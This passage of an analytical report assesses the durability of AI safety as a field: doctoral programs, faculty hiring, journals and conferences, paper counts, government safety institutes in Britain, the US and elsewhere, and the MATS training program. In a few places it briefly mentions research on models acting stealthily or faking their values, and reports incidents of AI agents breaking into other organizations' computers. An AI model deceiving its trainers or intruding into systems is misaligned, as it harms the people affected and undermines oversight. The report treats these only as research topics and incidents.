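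Most future specialists probably train less formally, by finding a professor in an ordinary computer science department who will supervise the topic. The 80,000 Hours list, meant to help students find such supervisors, includes 11 in interpretability but only two in the alignment of systems that interact with each other. A student interested in the second area has few places to apply, and may have to change her subject if one of those two supervisors moves to a company.

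Some organisations have funded doctoral students individually. The Future of Life Institute awards doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships named after the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and refers applicants to its faculty list to find a mentor. The Future of Humanity Institute began funding doctoral students at Oxford in 2018, in subjects from law to zoology, but its scholarships ended when the institute closed.

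Courses are harder to count than doctoral programs because outsiders may not notice when a university lists one. Boaz Barak taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in 2025 while working at OpenAI, and Stanford has offered an introductory course. The best-known textbook is probably *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Professors anywhere can teach from it without any personal connection to him.

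An AI safety course is better evidence that the field will last if the department offers it every year and would find another teacher if the first one left. A new elective that depends on one enthusiastic professor is weak evidence. A course required for computer science students would be very strong evidence, because the department would need to hire people to teach it.

### Have graduates become professors?

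Some alumni of AI safety programs now hold faculty posts. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton are alumni of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Zhijing Jin, who received a Buterin fellowship in 2022, is now an assistant professor at Toronto and appears on both lists of supervisors. She could supervise the next generation of fellows, as some former fellows must if the field is to replace its own researchers.

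These are a few successes out of an unknown number of attempts. Sadigh also began her doctorate in 2012, four years before the center existed, so the center can explain only part of her career. The 28 assistant professors on the Future of Life Institute's list are more encouraging, because they show that departments are willing to hire young people who say publicly that they care about existential safety. But many of them may have trained in another subject and become interested afterwards.

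Stanford's AI Index reported that in 2021 about 65% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry and 28% took academic jobs. If graduates of the two British centres split the same way, about 34 of 120 would stay in universities. Many of those would start as postdocs, so fewer would become professors.

York plans to admit about twelve doctoral students a year and has advertised about one lectureship in AI safety a year. Even if York kept to these rates and always hired its own graduates, about eleven in twelve would have to find work elsewhere. That is normal for a doctoral program, and some of them could get posts in machine learning or software engineering.

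Nobody seems to have published a list of doctoral graduates in AI safety and the jobs they went on to hold. Someone could compile one with fairly little work from the two British centres and the Buterin fellows, and within about ten years it would provide the first real estimate of the self-replacement ratio.

### Do universities suit the work?

Many AI safety researchers doubt that universities are a good place for their work. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a researcher's forum post from about 2022, argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field, and a long dispute followed in the comments.

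One critic objected that universities reward publication. A professor needs papers before her tenure review, so she has a reason to choose problems she can solve in a few months with existing models. The hardest questions about future systems may produce nothing publishable for years. The post's author had already argued that having to publish is partly a benefit because it forces researchers to state a problem precisely and show that a solution works. In a young field with few agreed tests, researchers can easily mistake an interesting discussion for progress.

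The growth in conference papers partly supports the reply. Over 80% of the safety papers checked at leading conferences in 2026 had no visible tie to a dedicated safety organization, so ordinary academic incentives can evidently attract people to the subject. But Silva's collection contained only two papers on control. The incentive to publish seems to draw researchers to safety topics that resemble the rest of machine learning, and much less to other safety topics.

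The same critic also complained that academia is slow and might solve alignment in a hundred years when the world needs a solution in ten. American doctorates often take five years or more. A student who started in autumn 2021 chose her subject before ChatGPT existed and might now be writing her thesis about models that nobody uses. Defenders of universities can reply that a doctorate teaches someone how to do research, and that a sensible supervisor lets the topic change. A commenter more sympathetic to universities expected graduate students to get better mentoring on average than people working alone or in nonprofits, but to work mostly on irrelevant problems.

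Universities also struggle to match companies' spending. Training a leading model costs far more than a university laboratory's budget, though universities can avoid part of this cost by using models that companies release for anyone to download. Company researchers can study models before release, and they are paid much better. The post at the University of Oxford offers £35,681 to £39,424 a year, and a leading AI company might pay someone with the same skills several times as much. In the forum dispute, one participant noted that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs led a model to its answer, came from universities. The critics also had a good example, since much of the progress in tracing computations inside neural networks came from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic.

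People disagree most sharply about whether donors should endow chairs. One commenter suspected that a university would accept money for a professorship in AI safety, spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases. He preferred to fund a particular project by a particular professor, which a donor can judge on its merits. His fear is reasonable, and the broad terms of the Cambridge chair show how this could happen without anyone acting dishonestly. But a project grant ends when the project does, so a donor who insists on choosing the research will mostly have to keep paying for it.

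The author and his main critic eventually agreed that each project should go wherever it fits best. The remaining disagreement is partly about time. Someone who expects the decisive period to end within five years has little reason to fund a thirty-year post, and may be right to prefer a company or a small nonprofit. If the problem takes decades to solve, the field will need professors who can still supervise students after today's donors have moved on.

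## Does AI safety have journals, conferences and societies of its own?

AI safety has one young society, which holds a yearly conference, and an alignment journal that began inviting papers in 2026. A slightly older conference on secure machine learning covers some of the same topics. But researchers publish most of their safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences, which the field doesn't control.

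### A society that began in 2024

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the closest thing AI safety has to a learned society. Stuart Russell, the founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, chaired its steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November, according to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates.

IASEAI held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, according to ICT4Peace, another affiliate. Attendance was free and by invitation only, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference was also in Paris, a year later. An admiring Forbes article, *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*, puts its attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries.

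The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference for that second meeting, dated July 2026, has 58 items. One tests whether leading models can act stealthily, and another proposes an international agreement against building superintelligence too early. Others are about generating test scenarios for self-driving cars and predicting foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario. A society this broad can recruit from many departments, but someone who cares only about loss of control might find just a few relevant talks.

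People could probably still read IASEAI's proceedings if it closed, because they are on the website of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). IASEAI takes the copyright, while AAAI's publishing arm, AAAI Press, prepares the files and registers a permanent identifier for each paper.

IASEAI's money is less secure. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and the institute's 2026 page of the same name records another of $1.95 million. Other donors may contribute too, but a society that relies on repeated grants from one nonprofit is at risk because they may not be renewed. IASEAI also still depends on Russell, its president. Its interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, came from Russell's centre at Berkeley.

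### Conferences that share part of the subject

The Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) belongs to the IEEE, the engineering institute that also runs the largest surviving cybernetics society. The IEEE held the fourth SaTML in Munich in March 2026. The conference's topics include attacks on machine-learning systems, defences against them, privacy and fairness. A paper on extracting patients' records from a hospital's model would be a more obvious fit than one on whether a future model might fake its values.

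SaTML, the IEEE's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, has already changed program chairs. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto was program chair of the first conference in 2023. The 2026 program chairs were Konrad Rieck of the Berlin research institute BIFOLD and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*. The IEEE has income from members, library subscriptions and hundreds of other conferences, so SaTML doesn't depend on philanthropists who care about AI.

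AI ethics has had its own conferences for longer than AI safety has. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) have run the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) since 2018, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, lists the ninth edition for October 2026. The ACM also runs FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Both conferences accept some safety work, especially on governance, but people mostly go to them for research on bias and other present harms.

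AAAI's main conference has had a special track for alignment papers since 2025. The track has its own referees, which helps with papers that other referees might find strange, but AAAI can merge or drop it when it plans the next year's program. Workshops are even less secure, because organizers have to compete for a place every year and even a popular workshop may not return. NeurIPS hosted one on machine-learning safety in 2022, and interpretability researchers organized workshops at ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025.

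### The Alignment Journal

For years AI safety had no journal of its own. ETO's *How we define AI safety* cited the lack of an authoritative "Journal of AI Safety" as one reason ETO had to write its own definition.

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to fill part of this gap. Its founders started with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Eight senior editors, including professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, make the scholarly decisions, including whom to add to the board or remove from it. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, are leading the launch but expect to hand over to permanent staff and eventually an editor-in-chief. This is a sensible plan for succession, though nobody has tested it yet.

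The journal is a project of Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, but it is expected to become independent. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a smaller amount. Its known funding therefore covers about a year, which is less time than many papers take to go from submission to publication in an ordinary journal.

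The editors want papers whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem about what oversight can guarantee would qualify. They will normally reject a new benchmark, or a test of a model's dangerous capabilities that comes without a theoretical advance. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on governance or security engineering. If the journal succeeds, it will give alignment theorists a place to publish, but most safety research will have to be published elsewhere.

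The new alignment journal may struggle to attract the best papers at first. An author can't publish the same work in both the journal and a conference, and a young computer scientist who needs tenure will usually prefer NeurIPS, which her colleagues already respect. But the journal allows substantial expansions of conference papers, so she could send a short version to NeurIPS and a longer one, with new results, to the journal. The journal also plans to pay reviewers and publish their names, according to *An Alignment Journal*, the post that first announced it. This could make reviews better and faster, but paying reviewers also makes the journal more expensive to run.

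The table compares the main venues. A gap means that there is no reliable figure. Submission numbers are missing for all of them.

| Venue | Began | Who controls it | Editions by early October 2026 | Size | Passed to new organizers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASEAI conference | 2025 | IASEAI | 2 | Over 800 people in 2026 | No |
| SaTML | 2023 | IEEE | 4 | 130 papers up to 2025 | Yes |
| AIES | 2018 | AAAI and ACM | 8 | 583 papers from 2020 to 2025 | Yes |
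| Alignment track at AAAI | 2025 | AAAI | 2 | Gap | Gap |
| Alignment Journal | 2026 | Principles of Intelligence | None yet | 8 senior editors | No |

The two venues with the best claim to be AI safety's own have the least secure funding, and neither has yet changed leaders. Owning a venue still matters, even when it is fragile. The American Society for Cybernetics lost control of its journal to the publisher, so the Alignment Journal's editors would benefit from settling who owns the name and website before the journal leaves its parent organization.

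### Forums, preprints and company blogs

Safety researchers also publish a great deal without formal peer review. The best-known venue is the Alignment Forum, a website where approved members post research and others comment. Yudkowsky founded the discussion site LessWrong in 2009, and new people had taken it over by the time its team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018. The Alignment Forum also absorbed the posts of an earlier forum run by Yudkowsky's nonprofit. It therefore has a stronger record of surviving a change of organizers than IASEAI or the Alignment Journal has so far.

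The forum's main advantage is speed. A researcher can post a half-finished idea and learn within days that someone has found a counterexample. *An Alignment Journal*, a later post about the new journal's policies, says that a few papers on the forum get deep scrutiny but most get little expert review unless they are very popular. Universities also give experts almost no credit for commenting. The post is arguing for a rival kind of publication, but the criticism is plausible, since neither careful comments nor most posts will help anyone get tenure.

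The preprint repository arXiv is a better archive. It gives each paper a permanent identifier and keeps old versions, so a reader can see what changed. Moderators check that a paper is suitable, but they don't referee it. A hiring committee will usually treat it as unfinished until a journal or conference accepts it. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has generally refused review articles and position papers that have not already passed peer review. This could be a nuisance for AI safety researchers, who often write position papers about risks they can't yet study experimentally.

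Companies can report work on unreleased models on their blogs, but they choose what to publish and can later edit or delete it. Outsiders often can't repeat the work because they lack access to the model. Many company researchers also send their papers to conferences, which solves part of these problems.

The journal Distill stopped publishing mainly because too few people were willing to edit it, not because it lacked money. Chris Olah and others founded it in 2017 to publish clear, interactive explanations of machine learning, and it carried some of the early work on tracing computations inside neural networks. In 2021, its volunteer editors announced a break because they were burnt out. The articles are still online, but Distill hasn't resumed publication, and Olah's team at Anthropic now publishes much of its work on its own site.

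### Where do safety papers appear?

The most recent count of conference papers is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classified 2,328 as AI safety:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
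| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

These conferences publish far more safety papers than the dedicated ones do. IASEAI's latest proceedings have 58 items and SaTML has averaged about 43 papers a year, counting papers of any kind. ICLR and ICML alone published roughly ten times that combined number of safety papers in 2026.

Roytburg and Miller looked at a wider range of venues, starting with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in 12 conferences and proceedings series covering machine learning, language processing, and safety and ethics. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", "corrigibility" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the safety terms found 91% of the safety papers but also matched 41% of the papers they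 should have left out. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model check every match, which left 6,442 papers.

About 77% of the 6,442 papers Roytburg and Miller counted appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. FAccT published 814, AIES 535 and SaTML 112. Roytburg and Miller don't divide each venue's papers into safety and ethics, but 2,874 papers overall matched only safety terms. SaTML would account for less than 4% of those even if all its papers were among them.

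Their data also give some indication of whether authors stay in the field. Of the 20,690 people who wrote these papers, only 4,564 (22%) wrote more than one in the six years. That is low for a field that needs long careers, but partly because so many people joined near the end of the period and had little time to write a second paper. The same count in 2030 would be much more informative.

ETO's broad definition covers the widest range of articles. Its staff labelled articles by hand, and its analysts used rules based on keywords and other clues to train a classifier. In the latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, American authors have 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Articles with American authors grew by 66% over the period and those with Chinese authors by 365%. China's growth makes this broad kind of safety research less dependent on American universities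 and donors.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

Safety and ethics researchers could in principle support each other's venues, and IASEAI's name refers to both fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same group, and concluded that the two communities are deeply divided.

They describe two arguments that keep AI ethics and AI safety researchers apart. Many ethics researchers think that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that ethics recommendations, such as making a system more just, are too vague to build into a model. The first argument is strongest when both groups compete for a fixed budget. It is weaker if, for example, a donor who worries about extinction would otherwise have given to pandemic prevention.

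Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the two groups depend on a few authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with very many others, and has little to do with which authors work on safety and which on ethics.

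Their evidence on distance is mixed too. Five or fewer co-author links connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But the figure for two ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched terms from both lists. One shared term is enough for that, so it doesn't prove that they work in both fields, but it does suggest that the boundary is easier to cross than the 83.1% implies.

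A joint society therefore seems feasible. It would have more potential members and perhaps more funders than a society for alignment alone. But ethics researchers already have AIES and FAccT, and may see little reason to pay dues to a third organization whose founders are better known for their concern about superintelligence.

### Acceptance by a larger field, or no independent one?

The growth at general conferences could mean that machine learning researchers have accepted AI safety. Referees who are independent of the field's founders now approve hundreds of safety papers a year, and computer science departments count those papers toward promotion. The conferences earn money from registrations and sponsors, so they would continue if every safety donor left. They also recruit many referees from among their authors, so as more safety researchers publish there, more of them will judge the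 next year's submissions.

The presence of safety papers at machine learning conferences could also mean that AI safety depends on another field's venues. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 73% of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Over eight years, these conferences published only 26 papers on policy and governance, nine on control and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Subjects close to ordinary machine learning are therefore much better represented there than those most concerned with losing control of AI.

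When NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) began in 1987, it brought together people who studied brains and people who built artificial networks. Machine learning later took over most of the program. Computational neuroscience survived partly because its researchers had journals, departments and, since 2004, their own conference, Cosyne. Researchers in AI control and governance would have much less institutional support if NeurIPS moved away from their subjects.

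Both readings seem right, but about different research. Interpretability probably doesn't need its own conference to survive, whereas control and governance would benefit from one. It would help to know why so few control and governance papers appear at the large conferences. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, including those for most rejected papers, so someone could check whether referees turn down control papers unusually often or researchers rarely submit them. A venue with its own referees would help quickly if referees are the obstacle, but a new journal could have the same trouble finding authors if researchers rarely submit because they see no career benefit in a formal paper.

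## How secure are the government AI safety institutes?

Britain's AI Security Institute has funding until 2029 or 2030, longer than most philanthropic grants last. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in early November 2026. Neither institute is established by a law of its own, and both changed their names within a year of a new party taking power.

### What the institutes do, and why a state pays

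AI companies give government safety institutes access to new models, often before release. Institute staff might test, for example, whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, or how easily a user could get round its safeguards. The company can then fix some of the weaknesses, and ministers learn what to expect from new models. Some institutes also do their own research, write technical standards or give grants to outside researchers.

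Unlike a philanthropist, a government is responsible for national security, so it has a reason to keep funding this work whatever donors think. It can also show its testers classified intelligence about weapons, and it could pass a law requiring companies to cooperate.

But governments change their minds for reasons unrelated to the research, as von Foerster found after the Mansfield Amendment. They may also be reluctant to publish a result that embarrasses them or a company they favour.

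An institute without legal powers depends on goodwill as well as money. In September 2026, Donald Trump asked American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American testing was complete (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). For a few weeks, the British institute could not do part of its main job, despite having a full budget. The companies later restored access, and the institute had resumed testing by mid-October (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

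### The main bodies in late 2026

The table gives basic facts for nine bodies. A gap means there is no reliable figure. Outside Britain and the United States, most figures date from a body's launch or first years, and small institutes inside larger agencies rarely have a separate public budget.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Staff | Budget | Money committed until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Ministers' decision; part of the Cabinet Office | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year | March 2029 or March 2030 |
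| United States: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (renamed in 2026) | November 2023 | Commerce Department decision; part of its standards institute, NIST | Less than a third of Britain's | $10 million a year | One fiscal year at a time |
| European Union: AI Office | February 2024 | European Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | Over 125 in 2025 | Gap | End of 2027, with the EU's long-term budget |
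| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Government decision; hosted by a public IT agency | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Government designation of a university centre | Gap | S$50 million for the host centre, announced in 2022 | Gap |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Government decision; part of the industry department | Gap | C$50 million over five years | About March 2029 |
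| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Government decision, later the AI Basic Act | About 30 planned at launch | Gap | Gap |
| India: AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Government decision; part of the IndiaAI Mission | Gap | Gap | About 2029, with the mission |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Government decision; part of the industry department | Gap | A$29.9 million | Gap |

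The EU's staff figure isn't comparable with Britain's, because many of the AI Office's employees enforce rules or promote European AI companies.

The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave the country's institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government set day-to-day budgets to March 2029 and capital budgets to March 2030, which is why the table gives two dates. The annual figure comes from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*. At that rate, the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so the two figures are consistent.

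HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in the 2026 Budget, but did not specify which years it covers. If the money is spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by nearly half.

Britain's funding is almost six times the American centre's according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and nearly nine times according to Mint's figure, converted to dollars. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, but on any of these figures it spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

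### Closing an institute, with and without a law

Ministers created the British institute without legislation. Civil Service World described it in 2025 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which means it was part of a ministry and had no separate legal existence. Ministers can close such a body, merge it with another or change its purpose simply by announcing it.

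Andy Burnham abolished the department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. The change didn't require an election, since Burnham took over from a prime minister of his own party. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) covers the institute's move in part of one sentence.

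The institute may benefit from being closer to the prime minister, especially as the new AI minister attends cabinet. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Losing staff is a greater danger for an AI institute than for most public bodies, since its best researchers could earn much more at a company.

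Establishing an institute by law makes closing it slower and more public. Britain's regulator of fertility clinics was created by a 1990 law. When a new government decided in 2010 to abolish it, ministers had to seek powers from Parliament and consult the public, and in 2013 they dropped the plan. If the regulator had been a directorate, the government would probably have closed it in the first year.

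However, a statute doesn't guarantee money. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science. The office closed after Congress stopped funding it in 1995, although Congress never repealed the law.

Of the nine bodies, the EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. The European Commission set it up by its own decision, but the AI Act later gave the Commission duties towards the developers of general-purpose models, and the office carries out those duties. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine those developers from August 2026. A future Commission could rename the office or move its staff, but it would still have to carry out these duties unless the European Parliament and the member states changed the law. South Korea's law is weaker because it allows, but does not require, the science minister to run a safety institute.

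American legislators have tried to establish their centre in law. A version of the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act passed committee in 2024 but went no further. Four senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in February 2026 (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

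Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the centre, but Congress would set the actual amount in separate annual laws. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million and offered an amendment to that effect, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the work would cost. Neither bill seems to have passed by early November 2026.

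### New names in 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He called the change "the logical next step" and said the institute would focus on risks such as cyber-attacks, fraud and weapons, according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

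The US followed in June, when Donald Trump's administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Joe Biden's administration had founded the institute in 2023. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It also changed its name in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes". The network has organized joint tests, including one of AI agents in several languages, but no treaty binds its members. It could dissolve without any national institute losing its budget, so it adds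 little to the field's durability.

### Did the safety research change?

In Britain, research on alignment grew after the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Five months after the change, the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research. In a statement quoted by DIGIT, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The fund and the statement suggest that the institute still worries about losing control of AI.

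Many people would classify most of the work the institute gave up as AI ethics. On a narrow definition of safety research, the field therefore lost very little under the new mandate, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the field to include bias and privacy, could reasonably see the change as a serious loss.

The American evidence is less clear. Obernolte said in January 2026 that the centre had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety. But in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders have had little way to check on its work since.

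Unpublished tests can still protect the public if officials act on them. They do much less for a research field, because other scientists can't learn from them or find mistakes in them.

### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with three companies.

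Officials also made major decisions without relying much on the centre. When the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested one of them only days earlier. Transformer concludes that the centre's findings had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government were legally required to listen to the centre.

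At the end of September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its parent institute, NIST, updated its 2017 topic page, *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. The page still lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as the agency's work.

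A change in who supervises the centre could matter more. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would work under two White House officials. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that Burns's replacement had also resigned and that the head of NIST was filling in.

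Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. The move would make the centre more useful to this administration, but a later president might see its staff as her predecessor's people and replace them.

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force in October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It may recommend requiring companies to tell the government about security breaches. But it is a committee of senior officials rather than a laboratory, and one Democratic congresswoman criticized it for lacking authorization from Congress.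 Its creation is therefore weak evidence that the government will pay for safety research in five years.

### Britain's new plans

Britain spent more in 2026 but also did not create new legal powers. In October the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which set out measures following several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, objected that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Ministers were still considering whether to require reporting of serious incidents.

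Professional Security's *Budget comments* records that the Budget later that month put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. The Budget also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. These bodies could employ safety researchers if the AI Security Institute closed. But they could also take over the parts of its work that the government values most, which would give a future minister a reason to close it.

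### How much outside research do they fund?

Britain's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government institute funding safety research elsewhere. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The government also said in its announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would follow.

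*The Alignment Project* offers between £50,000 and £1 million for a typical project. Some applicants can also get up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors may put money into start-ups. If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, as the AI Security Institute indicates, the average grant was about £450,000. That could pay a small university team for a couple of years, but it is not permanent funding.

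The first round was about $36 million, roughly three times Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It was also more than three years of the American centre's budget.

However, the British state pays for only part of the fund. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's institute and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It is unclear how much comes from British taxpayers. Having several funders protects the fund if one withdraws, but researchers who study whether companies can control their models might prefer not to need those companies' money. The companies can also stop donating at any time.

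The AI Security Institute has also awarded 20 smaller grants of up to £200,000 each to protect hospitals, financial markets and other systems from AI failures, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The grants total at most £4 million. A Conservative government announced the program in May 2024, and the Labour government elected two months later went ahead with it.

Canada also passes part of its institute's money to outside researchers, through the research organization CIFAR. The American centre would struggle to do anything similar on $10 million a year.

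### Is a government institute the strongest marker?

The argument for treating government institutes as the strongest marker of a durable field is that the state is large, permanent and independent of the field's founders. The record since 2023 partly supports this. New governments took over in both Britain and the United States, and neither closed its institute. The British institute has much more money than when it began, and the American institute's budget has stayed the same under both presidents. If a single foundation had created both institutes and its leadership had changed as completely, at least one would probably have closed.

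But three years is a short test, and although the institutes have survived, their purposes have been much less stable. The elections of 2024 led to new names and mandates in both countries. The changes in 2026 were arguably more disruptive, although neither country had held a national election to choose a new leader since 2024. A minister's priorities, as well as the election calendar, therefore help predict an institute's future.

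So far these changes have mostly moved the institutes towards national security, where governments' concerns overlap with those of AI safety's founders. Both want to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, but they share less concern about whether a future model might deceive the people who train it. If interest in that question faded, an institute could keep its staff and budget by testing cyber-weapons, as a Moscow institute kept going after it gave up its plan for a national computer network.

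The institutes also still rely on others to train their recruits, and the Alignment Project's grants help with this only while the funding lasts. If an institute closed, its experienced staff could benefit the rest of the field for a while, but only if other organizations had money to hire them.

A permanent university post is therefore a stronger marker that a particular person will keep working on a particular question, while a government institute is better at paying for large teams and getting access to unreleased models. A law requiring the institute to test advanced models would make it much stronger. Britain has the money and the staff but no such law. The EU has a law, but its AI Office is mainly a regulator and would have to buy or borrow much of the research it needs.

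## Do training programs such as MATS lead to lasting careers?

Most people who finish a program such as MATS probably find some work in AI safety soon afterwards, but nobody seems to have published good evidence on how many are still there three or five years later. The programs also appear to train far more people each year than the field has new jobs for. Employers are short of experienced researchers, who are needed to train the rest.

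### How MATS works

MATS pairs newcomers with working researchers, who supervise a project. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, describes the program's admissions for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

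MATS ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. It offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager to help keep the project on track. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. In 2024 the extension lasted only four months, and fellows generally had to find their own grants for it.

By its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years. It has since moved to three cohorts a year and shortened the first autumn program to ten weeks. If every cohort took 120 people, MATS would train 360 a year, about four-fifths of its total for the first four years. It still depends on a few philanthropic funders.

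Other programs differ in size and funding. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven, according to 80,000 Hours. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs policy fellowships and has at least 118 current and former fellows. Both have relied heavily on Coefficient Giving. Anthropic pays for its own fellowship program, which therefore depends on a single company rather than on philanthropists.

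### How many fellows find work in the field?

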